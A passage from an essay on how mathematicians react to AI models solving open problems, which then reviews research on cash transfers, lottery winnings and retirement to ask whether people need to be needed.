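Tasmin Chu's loss would remain. She was early in her career and had been working on a question about percolation, which concerns how things spread through random networks. She said she was grieving for the years of quiet thinking she had expected to spend on it, not for the answer. Suits would presumably reply that she can still have those years if she refuses to look at the solution, as William Seeker does, and carries on. The difficulty, as the mathematician Terence Tao pointed out, is that nobody can unhear a spoiler.

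Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist at Cambridge, tells a story that supports Suits. At about eleven, he set out to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which was then unsolved. He began with the case of cubes, unaware that Leonhard Euler had proved it more than two hundred years earlier. He wrote out some cubes and took the differences between them, then the differences between those:

- The cubes are 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125.
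- The differences between them are 7, 19, 37 and 61.
- The differences between those are 12, 18 and 24.
- The next differences are 6 and 6, and every one after that is also 6.

Gowers noticed that any power eventually gives a constant in this way. For cubes it is 3 × 2 × 1, for fourth powers 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and so on. He explains in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, 2026) that he never got from there to a proof, but later understood the topic much better for having found the pattern himself. The fact that Euler had got there first didn't spoil Gowers's happy hours with the cubes, but Gowers didn't know about Euler and hoped to prove something that nobody had proved.

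As an adult, Gowers has found coming second less fun. Twice he spent a long time on a problem and then saw a model solve it at the first attempt. In a post quoted in The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, he described this as having the rug pulled out from under his feet, though he was glad to have the solutions. He also runs a group that tries to teach computers to prove theorems by studying how humans do it. Language models can now prove interesting theorems without insights from that research, so the group has lost one of its main motivations. He still thinks the work is valuable because he wants to know how humans prove theorems.

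### Two people in the same library

According to the medallists' letter, solving problems is only a means to understanding. Gowers declined to sign it partly because he doesn't think this is true of everyone. He describes a spectrum from mathematicians who want above all to solve problems, and value understanding because it helps, to those who want above all to understand, and solve problems to get there. He includes himself among those whose temperament might seem wrong by the letter's account.

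This may explain why two mathematicians could imagine similar libraries and reach opposite conclusions. Daniel Litt pictures a library that holds a proof of every theorem, with excellent guides to explain them. He thinks mathematicians would be "unbelievably excited" and would start asking questions at once. Kirwin Hampshire pictures an author in a library that already contains every possible masterpiece, where a demonic librarian finishes each story she begins in a million variations. He thinks she would probably go on writing, but asks why anyone would put her through it. For him, creating new mathematics is a way to approach the divine, and he thinks people are offering reassurance when they say mathematicians can still write proofs for fun.

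Litt's visitors want to read, while Hampshire's author wants to write. A superintelligent machine could give the readers everything they asked for, and they would still have plenty to do, because it can't understand it for them any more than it could apologise on Martin's behalf. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, takes the readers' side and argues that the anxiety is about the wrong loss, since the product of the work is human understanding and theorems were always a by-product. That is a good reply to a mathematician who wanted to understand percolation, but it doesn't help someone who wanted to be the one who solved it.

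Steven Strogatz, who writes popular books about mathematics, thinks people are losing the chance to be a hero, the first to solve a problem and explain it to the world. He also found reasons for hope. One of his colleagues compared the models to a new telescope, since people still have to decide where to point it. In Korea JoongAng Daily's *Fields Medalist June Huh questions AI’s ability*, Huh, who works at Princeton, says that solving a major problem matters because it allows people to ask the next question. These arguments hold as long as humans are better at choosing questions. Tsimerman notes that people used to say AI would never do mathematics, and then that it would never do research.

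Richard Borcherds, who won the Fields Medal in 1998, says AI is already better than he is at research and teaching, with a few exceptions that he doesn't expect to last. According to Krone's *Fields-Medaillist gibt zu*, he finds it a little unsettling to have spent his life training for something that AI now does better. But he says there were always *n* people better than he was at mathematics, and now there are *n* + 1. He expects people to keep doing mathematics, as they have kept playing chess.

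Borcherds has a medal and a long career behind him, which must make it easier to be calm. He says that a student who starts now will probably never be ahead of the machines, and that some students are dropping out. It is hard to know what most mathematicians feel, because the people who wrote for Proofs and Prompts chose to, many within days of a shock, and the optimists at the July congress spoke before it. A better test would be to ask the same people again in five years, including those who have left the field.

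### A thousand dollars a month

Unlike Duminil-Copin, people who receive money without having to work for it haven't been outdone at anything, but they have less need for a job. OpenResearch, a nonprofit that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, helped to fund, ran the largest American trial of such payments. Starting in late 2020, it gave 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years, and gave another 2,000 people $50 a month for comparison. It assigned people to the two groups at random.

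*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found that people who received the larger payments worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the comparison group and were about two percentage points less likely to be in the labour market. They spent more of the freed time on leisure than on anything else. They didn't move into better jobs, and there was no clear overall increase in education or training, though younger people may have studied a bit more. A companion paper on health found that stress and mental health improved in the first year, but the improvement was gone by the second.

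The trial doesn't support the hope that people would use free time to transform themselves, or the fear that they would fall apart. It provides little evidence about purpose, because few people can live on $1,000 a month and everybody knew when the payments would end. Most recipients still had to work, and so did their friends.

### Lottery winners and pensioners

Some lottery prizes are large enough to let the winner stop working. In *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) surveyed more than 3,000 Swedish lottery players between five and 22 years after the draw. Because chance determined the size of the prizes, they could compare big winners with similar people who had won little or nothing. Big winners were more satisfied with their lives, and the effect didn't fade over more than a decade. The effects on day-to-day happiness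 and mental health were smaller. The popular belief that winners end up no happier than anyone else owes a lot to a 1978 study of only 22 winners.

Lottery winners mostly keep working. In an earlier study of Swedish lotteries, Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2017) found that winners' yearly earnings fell by about 1% of the prize, so someone who won $100,000 would earn roughly $1,000 less a year. Perhaps people like their jobs more than they admit, or perhaps most prizes are too small to retire on. Either way, these studies show that money is good for people, which few utopian novelists doubted, but they provide less evidence about whether idleness is good for people.

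Retirement is closer to what a utopia offers, since it usually lasts for life. Retired people report less sense of purpose on average than people who work, but that could be because illness makes people retire and also makes them feel aimless. Many people retire when they become eligible for a state pension, and reaching that age doesn't itself make anyone ill or aimless. *The Effects of Retirement on Sense of Purpose in Life* (Yemiscigil, Powdthavee and Whillans, 2021) used this to separate the effect of retiring from its causes in data on 8,113 older Americans, and found that retirement increased people's sense of purpose considerably.

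The gain in sense of purpose was mainly among people of lower social and economic status who had left jobs they disliked. This fits Ken Liu's complaint that customer service workers have to follow a script. The finding gives no reason to think that a surgeon who loves operating would gain a sense of purpose by stopping.

How people feel about not working also depends on what others think of them. Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2014), in *Changing Identity*, followed unemployed Germans who reached retirement. Their satisfaction with life rose once they could call themselves retired, even though they had no job before or after. Much of the misery of unemployment may come from failing to do what others expect, and nobody in a post-scarcity society would expect a neighbour to have a job.

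But feeling useless seems to be bad for people even when nobody expects them to work. Gruenewald, Karlamangla and colleagues (2007) followed Americans in their seventies for seven years. Those who rarely felt useful to others were more likely to become disabled or die, even after the researchers accounted for their initial health. Illness that the researchers missed might explain part of this, since frail people can do less for others. Still, of these studies, this one is the most relevant to Yudkowsky's claim that people need others to need them, and it gives the claim some support.

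### Still needed by somebody

The evidence from chess, the retirement study and, more weakly, the lottery studies suggests that people adapt. Lee's case, those of many of the mathematicians, and the study of usefulness suggest that people lose something. The two groups wanted different things. A machine doesn't stop a club player from having a good game, or a cashier who hated her job from getting her mornings back. But Lee wanted to be unbeatable and Zaremsky wanted to find something nobody had found, and more free time can't give them that.

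None of these people is redundant in every part of life, so the evidence can't show what would happen to people who were. Chess players still have human rivals and fans. Retired people look after grandchildren, sit on committees and drive friends to hospital, and most can look back on decades of work that somebody needed. Lottery winners and people in cash trials live in towns where nearly everyone else has a job. When one part of their lives stops mattering, people can rely on the others, but a superintelligent machine might weaken several at once.

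It might not weaken all of them. Duminil-Copin had to get his daughter back to sleep on the night that OpenAI's model solved 16 of his problems.
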